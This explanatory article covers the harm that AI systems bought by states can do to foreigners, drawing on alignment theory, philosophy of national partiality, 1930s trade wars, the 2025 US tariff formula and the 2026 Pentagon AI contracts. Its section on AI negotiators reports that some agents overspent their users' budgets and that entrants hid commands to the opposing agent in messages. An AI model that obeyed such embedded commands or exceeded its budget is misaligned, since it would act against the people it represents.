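# Externalities of AI systems procured to serve a single nation's interests

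## Harm to outsiders when a state buys AI for its own ends

Governments buy artificial intelligence (AI) systems for defence, trade policy and influence abroad, as well as for ordinary office work. The buying state specifies a system that will serve its own security and its own people's welfare, but the effects rarely stop at its border. An outsider, meaning a person who is neither a national nor a resident of the deploying state, may lose their livelihood, power supply or life because of the system, and may also gain protection from it. Outsiders cannot vote in the deploying state, have no contract with its suppliers and can seldom get a court there to hear a complaint.

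Some of the harm comes from the state's policy and some from the AI. A blockade starves people whether officers plan it on paper or with software. AI adds harm when it makes errors, or when it makes a harmful policy affordable on a scale that was too expensive before.

### Externalities and two kinds of alignment

In economics, an externality is a harm or benefit to someone outside a decision that the decision-maker does not take into account. For example, a factory owner may save money by not installing a filter, even though the fumes make the neighbours wash their curtains twice as often. Externalities can also be beneficial, as when a beekeeper's bees pollinate a neighbour's orchard.

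*Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) applies the idea of externalities to AI. "Alignment" usually means the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals that people want, but Korinek and Balwit point out that writers on the subject often don't specify which people. They distinguish direct alignment, in which a system pursues its operator's goals regardless of the effects on others, from social alignment, in which it pursues goals that take account of everyone it affects.

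They illustrate the difference with a man called Mark, who builds a recommendation model to keep the users of a social network engaged. The model succeeds, but it also polarises those users politically. If the polarisation dismays Mark, he gave the model too narrow a goal and direct alignment has failed. If he finds out and changes nothing, the same model, with the same effect, is doing what its operator wants, and social alignment has failed.

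A health ministry might buy an AI system to secure scarce medicines for its own population at the lowest price. If the system forecasts shortages better than any rival buyer can, the ministry can sign contracts weeks before prices rise. Patients at home get their drugs, but poorer ministries abroad buy later, pay more and treat fewer people. The system is working as intended, and improving it would only let the ministry buy sooner. Economists call an effect that travels through prices a pecuniary externality. Drug makers gain whatever the late buyers overpay, so that money is a transfer rather than a net loss, but the patients who go without treatment are still harmed.

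Korinek and Balwit also give an example of a harm that AI makes possible. When surveillance took many hours of human labour, governments reserved it for a few important suspects, and a law against watching everybody would have been unnecessary. Governments' wish to know what people are doing did not change, but AI let them watch everybody with little labour.

An AI system can be socially aligned at one level but not at the next. Korinek and Balwit describe two corporations whose AI systems take customers from each other. Each firm's losses are large, but society accepts them because competition under fair rules benefits consumers. This justification is weaker for competition between states, because no government above them sets the rules and no common electorate enjoys the benefits. Korinek and Balwit warn that alignment at the country level may not be enough because of military rivalry.

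A test based on what all of humanity agrees on would give outsiders little protection. Larger groups agree on less, so the test would probably cover only a few things, such as avoiding human extinction and keeping humans involved in the gravest decisions of autonomous weapons. A government could pass it and still do outsiders a great deal of damage.

### Who loses abroad, and who gains

A state at war might buy an AI system to choose which of the enemy's electrical substations to knock out. If the enemy's air-defence radars lose power, that loss is not strictly an externality, because the deploying state wants it and counts it as a gain. If a hospital in the same district also loses power, that is incidental harm to foreign civilians, which nobody sought, although somebody may well have foreseen it. A neighbouring country that buys power over the same lines may have blackouts too. It is a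 third country, neither the deployer nor the intended target, and is not involved in the war. A year later, the enemy might copy the method and use it on the deploying state's grid. Harm that returns to a state from its own action abroad is called blowback.

Adding these losses together gives silly results. A rule that counted an invading army's losses in full would forbid a small country to defend itself whenever the invader stood to lose more than the defender stood to save. The hospital's patients and the people in the third country have a much better claim to have their losses counted. Blowback is different because it harms the state's own people, so even a perfectly selfish government has reason to avoid it. Governments still miss it because the agency that buys the system is often not the one that has to deal with the consequences, which may take years to appear.

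An account of a national system's effects abroad must also include the benefits to foreigners. If the same war is fought to defend an ally, the blackout may keep missiles off the ally's cities, whose residents paid nothing for the system. A state that shares warnings of an attack or repairs a flaw in widely used software also helps foreigners who will never hear of it.

### A rule for deciding

A simple formula makes the trade-off visible. Let B be the gain at home, after subtracting any blowback, and let H be the harm abroad, leaving aside the losses of a hostile army. Let w be the weight on outsiders: how much a unit of harm to an outsider counts in the decision, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as harm at home). The state then follows this rule:

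deploy if B − wH > 0

Suppose a system's benefit to the state, B, is 10 and its harm to outsiders, H, is 15. A state that counts the harm fully gets 10 − 15 = −5 and does not deploy the system, while a state that counts it at half gets 10 − 7.5 = 2.5 and does. The state deploys at any weight below B/H, or about 0.67, even though total welfare falls by 5. A weight of 0.6 is hardly callous, since most people give strangers abroad much less than that when they decide how to spend their money.

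A state's partiality lowers total welfare only when the harm abroad is greater than the benefit at home (B = 10) but less than B/w, where w is the weight the state gives to harm abroad. If the harm is below 10, deployment raises total welfare, and even a selfish state makes the same choice as an impartial one. If the harm is above B/w, the partial state does not deploy either. The range in between runs from 10 to 20 at a weight of 0.5 and from 10 to 100 at a weight of 0.1. At a weight of zero, it has no upper limit.

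A state that underestimates the harm its AI system does to outsiders acts as if it gave that harm less weight. Suppose a system brings the state a benefit of 10 and does 15 in harm to outsiders. If the state weights that harm at 0.9 but detects only half of it, it will compute 10 − 0.9 × 7.5 = 3.25 and deploy the system in good faith. Korinek and Balwit observe that an operator may not know about the harm a system does and may have little incentive to find out. They suggest impact assessments modeled on the environmental studies that governments require before building a highway or an airport, and they think a legislature could make them compulsory for government projects. These assessments would help outsiders only if they covered effects abroad.

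The formula lets one group's gains offset another group's losses, a weakness that better measurement would not fix. Suppose an ally gains 6 from the system. Total welfare now rises by 1, since 10 + 6 − 15 = 1, so someone judging impartially by the total would approve. But the people who bear the 15 receive none of the 6. Korinek and Balwit concede that formulas that add up welfare can miss other things that matter in ethics, such as duties that hold regardless of the total. There is also no common unit for a ministry's savings and a child's death. The formula is useful for seeing what a government must be assuming when it goes ahead, but a procurement office could not rely on it to make decisions.

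### What national strategies offer outsiders

Published strategies give some idea of how governments would admit to weighing their citizens' interests against those of outsiders. In the epigraph to the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), President Trump calls "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a national security imperative. The plan promises jobs for American workers and a higher standard of living for all Americans. It mentions foreigners mostly as allies, customers or adversaries, and calls for allies to build on American technology and for adversaries to be denied advanced chips.

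The White House proposes to put pressure on allies that sell adversaries what American firms may not sell them. It would use secondary tariffs and a rule that extends American export controls to goods made abroad, according to *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), in an edition annotated by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. These measures would deliberately impose costs on third countries.

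American AI policy includes offers to other countries as well as threats. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes the Export of American AI Technologies* (2025) announces support for exporting full packages of hardware, models and applications, including some for healthcare, education and agriculture. Farmers and patients abroad could benefit from these. If the importing country pays the full price, the benefit comes from ordinary trade and is not an externality. Washington also has its own reasons for wanting customers abroad.

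The critics at CNAS mostly argue from American interests too. Vivek Chilukuri sees a tension between calling for dominance and asking allies to depend on American technology, because foreign governments already fear that Washington will use that dependence against them. Ruby Scanlon warns that if Washington imposes broad controls alone, American firms could lose the revenue that pays for their research. Both arguments concern harm to the United States, so they would persuade even a government that gave no weight to outsiders' interests.

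China's government describes AI in very different terms. Its Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), published three days after the American plan, calls AI "an international public good that benefits humanity". Another translation of the plan, China Government Network's *Action Plan on Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), includes a promise to help the global South gain real access to AI. According to China Daily's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026), a further plan released in July 2026 provides for more support for digital and AI skills in developing countries, and officials released ten case studies of Chinese cooperation abroad with it.

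The American and Chinese plans don't establish that AI systems bought by either state will give much weight to outsiders' interests. The American plan lists tasks for federal agencies, and the Pentagon issued its own AI strategy in January 2026. The Chinese plan is a diplomatic document that Beijing wrote for a foreign audience. Neither plan is a specification for a particular system, which is where such a weight would take effect. *The Dangers of AI Sovereignty* (Frazier, 2025) describes heavy Chinese state funding that keeps AI development in line with national security priorities. Wang and Jiang, researchers at a Shanghai governance centre, write that since the 2025 plan a few countries and companies have continued to concentrate the advantages in computing power, data and models.

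Frazier places France, a middle power with influence but without a superpower's means, in a general movement towards "AI sovereignty", meaning domestic control over data, computing power, talent and energy. The French state backs Mistral, the country's leading AI laboratory. According to Frazier, French officials put substantial effort into promoting Mistral and attracting capital at the Paris AI summit of February 2025, whereas the British and South Korean hosts of earlier summits had stressed shared safety rules. The French approach treats outsiders as investors and competitors.

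Middle powers are also outsiders. Late in the Biden administration, the United States issued a rule that sorted countries into three tiers for buying AI chips. Eighteen countries, including France, kept nearly unrestricted access, twenty-five adversaries got almost none, and most of the world faced a cap. The Trump administration later withdrew the rule, but Frazier thinks such experiences push countries to build everything at home and put military uses first, which leaves less money for health or climate research. These precautions then make other governments more suspicious.

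### How far a state may favour its own people

A government may reply that this is proper, since its job is to look after its own citizens. Philosophers and lawyers have argued for decades about how much that justifies. Robert Goodin, David Miller and Eyal Benvenisti agree that a state may give its citizens some priority, but none of them would let it ignore harm abroad.

*What Is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?* (Goodin, 1988) starts from an oddity in international law. A state may dam a river that lies wholly inside its territory, even if this harms its own citizens downstream, but it may not do this to foreigners when the river crosses a border. The same applies to factory fumes. American law set a $560 million cap on what the operator of a civilian nuclear reactor would owe after an accident, yet if the Fermi reactor in Detroit had spread fallout over Canada, the cap would not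 have limited Canadian claims under international law. The foreigner therefore has the stronger claim on some kinds of harm, which means w in the formula would be above 1.

Goodin rejects the explanation that a nation resembles a club whose members accept sacrifices because they share in the proceeds. Such a club would admit every guest worker who contributed more than he cost, and it would expel citizens with severe disabilities who never could. States do neither, and most people are glad that they do not expel such citizens.

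Goodin argues instead that duties to compatriots are shares of a general duty that everyone owes to everyone. When a swimmer is drowning off a crowded beach, a hundred rescuers would get in one another's way, so the duty falls on the lifeguard. Hospitals assign each patient to a doctor for a similar reason. On this view, borders likewise assign each person a protector. A state may therefore leave foreigners' ordinary needs to their own governments, but it may not injure foreigners. It also may not press its own citizens' claims hard against people whose government cannot or will not protect them, just as a hospital's doctors may not ignore a patient who was left off every list. Goodin thinks the present assignment is so poor that putting compatriots first is often wrong. This exception covers civilians in a collapsing state, who are among the people most likely to live under foreign surveillance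 or air strikes.

The argument uses old legal doctrine as a guide to morality, though Goodin admits that the two match only roughly. It also makes national feeling a matter of administrative convenience, which is not how most people experience it.

Miller, an Oxford political theorist, argues in *And Who is My Neighbour?* that special duties grow out of relationships, and that a nation is a relationship among people who share memories and want to go on living together. Nils Holtug, in *The Cosmopolitan Strikes Back*, examines the complaint that nationality is an accident of birth and so cannot justify unequal treatment. Miller answers in *A Response to Miller on Nationality and Global Equality* that a trait can be unchosen and still be relevant. In his view, having a nationality means being committed to people and expecting the same commitment from them, and a Swede who can pull only one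 of two people from the water may choose the fellow Swede.

Miller's partiality is stronger than Goodin's, but it mainly concerns help. In his account, people chiefly owe it to outsiders not to harm them. Harm includes killing and injuring, taking natural resources, forcing one-sided trade on the weak, ruling people without their consent, and ruining the environment they live from. If the 15 units of harm in the worked example consist of such things, neither a gain of 10 at home nor a gain of 20 would excuse them. Miller's list needs an exception for self-defence, which he leaves unstated in the essay. A state may ignore inequality as such once everyone's basic rights are secure, and it may also ignore many appeals for aid. It is hard to tell how many, and a critic in *What do we owe others as a matter of global justice* (2008) complains that Miller leaves the strength of these positive duties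 unclear.

Miller follows Cicero in holding that people should give others a benefit when they lose virtually nothing by doing so, and he calls it illiberal for a country to withhold technical advances merely "to preserve its position of relative advantage". This criticism applies only when the country has no other reason to withhold them. The US government would answer that a rival's access to chips does harm the United States, which is plausible for military uses but much harder to argue for a crop-disease model.

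Benvenisti, an international lawyer, proposes weaker substantive duties but stronger procedural ones. *Sovereigns as Trustees of Humanity* (Benvenisti, 2013) argues that governments hold power in trust for everyone their decisions affect, for three reasons. People cannot run their own lives if distant governments shape those lives without hearing them. Governments must recognise the equal worth of all individuals, so they owe foreigners a reason for treating them differently. And each state keeps for itself part of an earth that belongs to everyone.

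Benvenisti derives some minimal duties from this, which bind a state even when other states do not reciprocate. The state must consider foreigners' interests, give them a voice in the decision, and accommodate them where it loses nothing by doing so. Only catastrophes may oblige it to accept a loss. Suppose a ministry can choose between two systems, both worth 10 units at home, one of which does 15 units of harm abroad and the other 5. It must buy the second. If the second is worth only 9.5 at home, the duty to accommodate no longer applies. The ministry must still hear the foreigners out, but it may then buy the first system, gaining half a unit at home and doing ten more units of harm abroad. Benvenisti deliberately keeps the duties this small to avoid placing global burdens on states before they have a way to share them.

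Empires used the word "trustee" to justify ruling conquered peoples, according to a text from Tel Aviv University. Benvenisti replies that his version of trusteeship limits powerful states, because it brings foreigners into their deliberations but does not permit the states to enter foreigners' countries. In *Trustees of Humanity*, Benvenisti (2026) finds support in the International Court of Justice, which used the phrase in its 2025 opinion on climate change. However, the judges were writing about duties to future generations, which is a separate matter from what the law requires of a state that buys military AI.

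When a state buys AI for its own ends, the duty to give foreigners a voice may be the hardest of Benvenisti's demands to meet. A ministry can invite comments from abroad on a draft chemicals rule, but not on a targeting system it keeps secret, and the people who live near the targets have no way of learning that the system exists.

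## Trade policy that gains at other countries' expense, from the 1930s to AI

Tariffs are much less secret than targeting systems. A government has to publish them so that importers know what to pay, and the foreigners who lose by them usually have a government that can retaliate. Economists use the term "beggar-thy-neighbour" for policies that improve one country's position by worsening that of others. Much of what they know about such policies comes from the 1930s.

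### The Smoot-Hawley tariff

American farmers borrowed heavily to expand during the First World War, while the fighting held down harvests in Europe. When European farms recovered, crop prices fell and many American farmers lost their land. Herbert Hoover won the presidency in 1928 on a platform that promised higher tariffs on farm goods. Congress added protection for industry, and senators traded votes on particular rates. Hoover signed the Smoot-Hawley tariff on 17 June 1930. It raised the average US tariff on dutiable imports by about six percentage points, as Mitchener, Wandschneider and O'Rourke (2021) recount in *The Smoot-Hawley Trade War*.

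By the autumn of 1929, 35 countries and colonies had protested against 300 items in the tariff bill, including duties on Spanish imitation pearls and Finnish matches. Their protests fill 250 pages of the Congressional Record. More than 60% of the first group of protesters argued that the tariff was unnecessary because they already bought more from the United States than they sold to it. A Uruguayan newspaper put the country's 1928 exports to the United States at $10 million and its imports from there at $29 million, and called for a prohibitive tariff on American cars.

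Cars were a common target. Italy raised its duties on them by between 100 and 167%. Spain put new duties on cars, tyres and film equipment, which it did not make itself and imported almost entirely from the United States. Canada, which sent 43% of its exports to the United States, taxed 16 American products that made up nearly a third of its imports from there. Many countries had promised in treaties to charge every foreign supplier the same rate. By picking goods that came mostly from the United States, they could hurt American exporters without openly breaking that promise.

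The effect of this retaliation is hard to measure because the Depression was shrinking trade everywhere. Mitchener and colleagues collected quarterly figures on trade between 99 economies and fitted a gravity model, a standard statistical model of how much each pair of countries trades. Their version adjusts separately for every importer and every exporter in every quarter. If a slump makes Canadians buy less from every country, the adjustment for Canada accounts for that fall, and the estimate measures only the extra fall in what Canadians bought from the United States.

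US exports to countries that retaliated fell by an extra 28–33%, or 28–32% in the version Mitchener and colleagues published in 2022. For example, if the slump alone would have cut American sales to a country from 100 to 50, retaliation cut them further, to about 35. Countries that protested without formally retaliating also bought 15–22% less. The most important American exports to each retaliating market, above all cars, fell by a further third after accounting for the general decline in US exports to that market.

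Much of the collapse in American imports had nothing to do with tariffs. Imports fell by 41.2% between the spring of 1930 and the summer of 1932. The economic historian Douglas Irwin estimated that they would have fallen by 31.9% even if tariff rates had stayed the same, so higher rates explain somewhat less than a quarter of the fall. Congress legislated only part of the increase in rates. The rest came from falling prices, because many American duties were fixed sums per pound or per yard, which became a larger percentage of the price as prices dropped.

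The tariff can't have caused the Depression. Trade was less than a tenth of American income in the late 1920s, and estimates of the tariff's effect on US output run from a small gain to a loss of about 2%. The people who lost most from the trade war seem to have lived outside the United States. Mitchener and colleagues calculate that the retaliating countries lost roughly 8–17% of their gains from trade, meaning how much better off a country is with trade than without it. A summary of their work from the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, calls the effects on the United States "very small and mixed".

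Historians disagree about how much of this was retaliation. Irwin thinks most governments raised tariffs for reasons of their own, and a country that wanted to build a car industry would have taxed American cars anyway. Mitchener and colleagues took their list of retaliators from a 1930 article that included some countries still preparing to act. They found that the listed countries' purchases from the United States fell much more than their purchases from elsewhere. This is good evidence that the list was roughly right, but it can't show the governments' motives.

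### How a large country makes foreign sellers pay

In a 1937 essay quoted in *Competitive devaluations in the 1930s* (Ljungberg, 2022), the Cambridge economist Joan Robinson wrote that nations in a general slump play a game, "each one endeavouring to throw a larger share of the burden upon the others". A country that cuts its imports or pushes its exports gains work that other countries lose. They retaliate, and trade shrinks relative to output. She put tariffs, currency devaluations and wage cuts in the same category.

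Robinson was writing about unemployment, whereas the modern theory of trade agreements is about prices and applies in good times too. Staiger (2021) sets it out in *A World Trading System for the Twenty-First Century*, starting with a country too small to affect world markets. Foreign sellers can sell the same goods elsewhere, so they don't lower their price when this country taxes an import, and the country's own buyers pay the whole tariff. The tariff may be foolish, but it doesn't harm foreigners. Staiger concludes that if all countries were this small, a trade agreement would have no external harm to correct, even if the world were full of tariffs.

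A large country is different because foreign sellers have nowhere else to sell as much. Suppose such a country imports 50 million sacks of grain a year at $50 a sack, and its government adds a $20 tariff. If sellers still charged $50, buyers would have to pay $70 and would order less, leaving sellers with grain that other markets couldn't absorb. Sellers therefore lower their price. If buyers and sellers respond equally strongly to prices, buyers end up paying $60 a sack, sellers receive $40, and imports fall to 40 million sacks a year.

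The treasury collects $20 on each of those sacks, or $800 million. Half of this comes from the country's own buyers, who pay $10 more per sack, so that half is a transfer within the country. The other $400 million comes from foreign sellers, who receive $10 less per sack. The country also loses the benefit of the 10 million sacks it no longer imports. Buyers valued those at $50 to $60 each and used to pay $50, so the loss averages $5 a sack, or $50 million. The country's net gain is $350 million.

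Foreign sellers lose $450 million: $400 million on the grain they still sell and $50 million in profit from lost sales. The world as a whole is $100 million poorer. Under the decision rule for a state's choices, any government that gave foreigners a weight below about 0.78 would go ahead.

Now suppose the grain comes from a second country of the same size, which buys cloth from the first country on identical terms and can tax it the same way. The table shows each country's gain or loss compared with free trade, in millions of dollars, with the grain buyer's result first.

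| | Cloth buyer: no tariff | Cloth buyer: $20 tariff |
|---|---|---|
| **Grain buyer: no tariff** | 0, 0 | −450, +350 |
| **Grain buyer: $20 tariff** | +350, −450 | −100, −100 |

A country is $350 million better off with a tariff than without one, whatever the other country does. If the other country trades freely, the tariff brings a gain of $350 million instead of 0. If the other country has a tariff, it reduces the loss from $450 million to $100 million. Both countries therefore impose tariffs, and each ends up $100 million worse off than if both had traded freely. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

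The example depends on the two countries being equally strong. The economist Harry Johnson showed in the 1950s that a tariff war leaves all countries worse off when their economies are alike, but may leave some better off than under free trade when their economies differ. A small country that retaliates against a large one mostly taxes its own consumers.

### How reciprocal agreements remove the incentive

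Once both countries have tariffs, neither will abolish its own unilaterally, because that would cost it $350 million. If they abolish them together, the country that imports grain goes back to paying foreign farmers $50 a sack instead of $40, which costs it $400 million on the 40 million sacks it was importing. But its cloth makers also get $50 again instead of $40, which brings in the same $400 million. These amounts cancel, and each country recovers the $100 million that the tariff war was wasting.

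A joint cut thus leaves a country's terms of trade, the ratio of its export prices to its import prices, unchanged. In *Reciprocal Trade Liberalization*, Bagwell and Staiger (1996) argue that the central purpose of reciprocal agreements is to eliminate tariffs that governments set to improve this ratio. They find that this holds even for governments that set tariffs to please a domestic lobby. Such a government may still want to protect its steelmakers, but it can't make foreigners pay for that protection in a reciprocal deal.

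*An Economic Theory of GATT*, also by Bagwell and Staiger (1997), applies the argument to the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the 1947 treaty system that became the World Trade Organization (WTO). They show that reciprocity leads to efficient agreements only if countries also charge all their trading partners the same tariff. Otherwise two countries can bargain at the expense of a third. If the grain buyer drops its tariff for one supplier and keeps it for another, the favoured supplier takes customers from its rival, which has to cut its price further to sell anything.

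The threat of retaliation also discourages cheating on the agreement. A country that brings back its tariff gains $350 million in the first year if the other is slow to respond. After that, the tariff war costs it $100 million a year. Four years of those losses exceed the gain, so a government that expects to keep trading with its partner has good reason to keep to the agreement.

Neither government has to care about the other's farmers for this to work, because retaliation is a form of blowback. Staiger therefore bases the WTO's legitimacy on controlling the harm that governments do to one another through their policies, an argument he considers more general than the textbook case for free trade. Average tariffs on industrial goods fell below 4% once countries had carried out the agreements that created the WTO. But the arrangement protects people only to the extent that their government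 has something to offer or threaten.

### Devaluation, and why the first effect can mislead

Some policies that take business from a neighbour don't leave the world poorer. Until 1931, most major currencies had a fixed price in gold, and a central bank that had promised to pay gold for its notes couldn't print many more of them to fight a slump. Devaluing a currency meant raising the price of gold in that currency. Devaluation made the country's goods cheaper abroad and foreign goods more expensive at home, so it looked much like a tariff. Britain left the gold standard in September 1931, the United States in April 1933, and France in the autumn of 1936.

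Eichengreen and Sachs (1984), in *Exchange Rates and Economic Recovery in the 1930s*, a working paper that appeared in a journal the following year, argued that economists had been wrong to treat the two policies alike. They compared ten European countries and found that those that had devalued most by 1935 had generally recovered best. Setting 1929 at 100 for both measures, they fitted this line:

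industrial production in 1935 = 153.9 − 0.69 × gold value of the currency in 1935

The line gives industrial production of about 113 for Britain, whose currency had fallen to 59, and about 85 for France, whose currency was still at 100. Devaluation raised prices faster than wages, which made production more profitable. It also helped exports and let central banks lower interest rates.

When a country devalued, its neighbours lost customers, but lower interest rates could spread to them and encourage spending. In Eichengreen and Sachs's model, the benefit from lower interest rates can outweigh the loss of customers only if gold flows out of the devaluing country. According to the figures, gold had flowed in. Eichengreen and Sachs therefore accepted that individual devaluations had hurt the neighbours, but thought that the same policy could have helped everyone if countries had adopted it together.

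If every country devalues by the same proportion, exchange rates don't change and no country takes customers from another. But each central bank's gold is worth more in its own currency, so it can back more money. If the banks issue that money, interest rates fall and spending rises everywhere; otherwise the devaluation has no effect. Universal tariffs offer no similar benefit and leave every country in the bottom right-hand corner of the table.

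Eichengreen and Sachs's comparison shows that Britain did better than France, but not whether devaluation lifted Britain or pushed France down. Bouscasse (2026) tries to separate these effects in *Canst Thou Beggar Thy Neighbour?* In a 2024 version, he estimates that a 30% devaluation raised industrial production over three years by 6% or 14%, depending on the method, relative to countries that did not devalue. Using a model of several economies, he attributes almost all of this difference to growth in the devaluing countries. That result depends on the model, because comparisons between countries can't show what happened to the world as a whole.

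Direct evidence on trade supports the same conclusion. Ljungberg studied exchange rates and trade in fourteen industrial countries and found that devaluation had few harmful effects on neighbours, none of them lasting. He also revives an observation by Ragnar Nurkse, the main writer of a 1944 League of Nations study, that devaluations raised the price of gold by as much as 70% and so enlarged the world's monetary reserves. Interest rates fell around the world, although Robinson had expected beggar-thy-neighbour policies to raise them.

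But devaluations angered other governments. France put a surtax on goods from Britain and other countries whose currencies had fallen. *Currency devaluations and beggar-my-neighbour penalties*, by the economic historian Thilo Albers, finds that the countries still on the gold standard used trade barriers to punish those that had left. These penalties cut trade by about as much as a modern regional trade agreement increases it. So even a devaluation that did neighbours little direct harm could start a round of tariffs that harmed everybody. Governments might have avoided much of this by agreeing on the devaluations beforehand.

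### The "reciprocal" tariffs of April 2025

On 2 April 2025, President Trump announced what he called reciprocal tariffs on nearly all of America's trading partners. In trade agreements, reciprocity means that countries make matching concessions. Trump meant that the United States would charge other countries "approximately half of what they are and have been charging us" (quoted by the National Taxpayers Union, an American lobby for lower taxes). But Fortune (2025) reported the next day that the calculation used only those countries' trade with the United States, not the tariffs they actually charged.

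The Office of the United States Trade Representative (USTR), the agency that negotiates American trade agreements, published the method in *Reciprocal Tariff Calculations*. It sets out to find the tariff on each country that would bring US imports from that country down to the level of US exports to it:

tariff = (m − x) / (ε × φ × m)

Here m is US imports from the country and x is US exports to it. The term ε is the percentage by which imports fall when their price rises by 1%, and USTR set it at 4. The term φ is the share of a tariff that shows up in import prices, and USTR set it at 0.25. Since 4 × 0.25 = 1, the formula reduces to the trade deficit divided by imports. The White House halved the result and set a minimum tariff of 10%. The Tax Foundation, a Washington tax-policy group, pointed out that USTR's document was about the tariff needed to balance trade, but the administration seemed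 to be using the result as a measure of foreign countries' tariffs.

Lesotho, a small, poor country surrounded by South Africa, had the highest rate. In 2024, the United States bought $237.3 million of goods from Lesotho, much of it clothing, and sold it $2.8 million of goods. The deficit of $234.5 million was 98.8% of what the United States bought. The White House listed this as a 99% tariff that Lesotho charged the United States, and announced a 50% tariff in return.

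The formula assumes that a 99% tariff would raise import prices by about 25% and that Americans would then buy 99% less. Trade with Lesotho would balance at $2.8 million each way, so the "balancing" tariff would nearly end Lesotho's sales to the United States. USTR reasons that a persistent deficit reveals trade barriers and other unfair policies. But people in Lesotho have little money to spend on American goods, and a country can sell jeans to one place and buy its food and fuel from another.

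The value of φ matters a great deal to foreign sellers. For a pair of jeans that leaves Lesotho at $10, a 50% tariff raises the importer's cost by only an eighth, to $11.25, if the factory cuts its price to $7.50. Few clothing factories could afford that cut. USTR's evidence was that earlier tariffs on China had little effect on American shop prices, but those prices also depend on how much of the cost retailers absorb. According to Mitchener and colleagues, studies of prices at the border found that nearly the whole cost of the 2018–19 tariffs was passed on to American buyers. If so, tariffs harm Lesotho more through lost orders than through lower prices.

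An article from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a conservative think tank, argues that this mistake made the rates four times too high. With φ at 1, Lesotho's 99% becomes about 25%, or about 12% after halving. USTR could reply that its choice of ε was cautious, since it cited recent evidence for a long-run value near 2, which would have doubled every rate. With ε at 2 and φ at 1, Lesotho's balancing tariff is 49%, almost exactly what the White House announced. A formula whose results vary this much across plausible inputs is a poor basis for tariffs that affect a country's livelihood. Yotov (2026) and two World Bank economists estimated separate responses for different products and trading partners, and their balancing tariffs are much smaller than the April 2025 rates for most countries.

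Lesotho had no useful way to retaliate. If it had stopped buying American goods altogether, the United States, a country of more than 300 million people, would have lost $2.8 million in export sales. China could raise its own tariffs and bargain, but a country like Lesotho could not make the threat of retaliation that holds trade agreements together.

US law eventually did more for Lesotho than bargaining power could. The general 10% tariff took effect on 5 April, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier. On 9 April, Trump suspended the higher rates for most countries for 90 days, and at the end of July he set Lesotho's at 15%. Meanwhile, American importers and several US states had challenged the tariffs in court. On 20 February 2026, the Supreme Court ruled that the emergency-powers law behind the tariffs did not authorise them. USTR lists an order from the same day, titled "Ending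 Certain Tariff Actions", and a temporary import surcharge under a different law, Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974. Section 122 limits a surcharge to 15% and to 150 days unless Congress extends it.

The case was about whether the president or Congress has the power to tax imports. Harm to foreigners was not at issue, and they benefited because their interests happened to match those of American importers.

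### Chatbots, customs and AI negotiators

Soon after the announcement, people on social media noticed that chatbots would suggest much the same formula. The Verge, a technology news site, asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok for an easy way to calculate tariffs that would balance trade with each partner. All four suggested a calculation based on dividing the deficit by imports.

Nobody has established that officials used a chatbot. The resemblance is weak evidence, because anyone asked for an easy calculation that brings each deficit to zero will probably divide the deficit by imports. News reports summarised by the National Taxpayers Union give a different account, in which officials from several agencies gathered information on foreign trade barriers and drew up a number of formulas to reflect them, and Trump chose the one based only on the deficit. Axios' *How to read the White House's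 tariff formula* (2025) reports that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, defended the formula on television the next day.

Even if a chatbot had supplied the formula, most of the harm to Lesotho would have come from the policy. Trump wanted to balance trade country by country, and any method that did this would have hurt poor countries that sell clothes to Americans and buy little from them. The chatbot would have been responsible only for the harm a better adviser could have prevented, such as by using the right value for φ or noticing what the formula would do to Lesotho.

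There is little public evidence that governments use AI to set tariffs or negotiate trade agreements, but there is better evidence that they use it in customs work. Since 2014, Brazil's customs service has used a machine-learning system called SISAM to estimate which import declarations contain errors, which helps officers decide what to inspect. Such a tool mostly enforces existing rules. Honest foreign exporters gain when it catches competitors who cheat, but lose when it wrongly flags their goods and delays a shipment. The importer can complain to the customs service about the delay, but a foreign exporter that loses its next order as a result usually can't.

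Experiments with AI negotiators have mostly concerned private bargains. In *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology held a competition in which people wrote instructions for AI agents, which then negotiated well over 100,000 times. Warm agents did better overall, while dominant ones were especially good at claiming a larger share. Some entrants used tricks that work only on machines, such as hiding commands to the other agent in their messages. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), Shenzhe Zhu and colleagues had AI agents buy and sell consumer goods. Some models got much better deals for their users than others, and some agreed to spend more than their budget.

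These results don't transfer directly to trade talks, which take years and involve legislatures, lobbies and threats. But they suggest that a ministry with a weaker model could lose ground to one with a stronger model, and poor countries are more likely to have the weaker one. If two states each buy an agent and score it on national gains, the agents may also find a deal that raises both scores by taking customers from a third country. Bagwell and Staiger's condition of equal treatment is meant to prevent such deals, but an agent would follow it only if its buyer had included it in the specification.

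## The Pentagon's 2026 AI contracts and the people they protect

Governments rarely publish the specifications of the AI systems they buy. But in early 2026, the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, publicly disputed two contract restrictions with one of its suppliers. Much of the wording that AI companies offered, accepted or refused has since become public through court filings, company statements and news reports. The dispute was mostly about protecting Americans, although most of the people a military spies on or shoots at are foreigners.

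### How "any lawful use" became a standard term

In July 2025, the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with four AI companies: Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages of contract documents, many heavily redacted, that the news site obtained by suing under the Freedom of Information Act. The companies agreed to build prototypes for work ranging from logistics to "warfighting", brief officials on the technology's direction, and forecast the dangers of their own products. The stated goal was to improve American military advantage and decision-making. A prototype could fully achieve that goal regardless of its effects on people abroad. Korinek and Balwit call this direct alignment.

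American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon had a special version called Claude Gov. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes terms of use that were looser than the public's and by January 2026 allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. The terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine attacks people without a human decision.

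In the autumn of 2025, the department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

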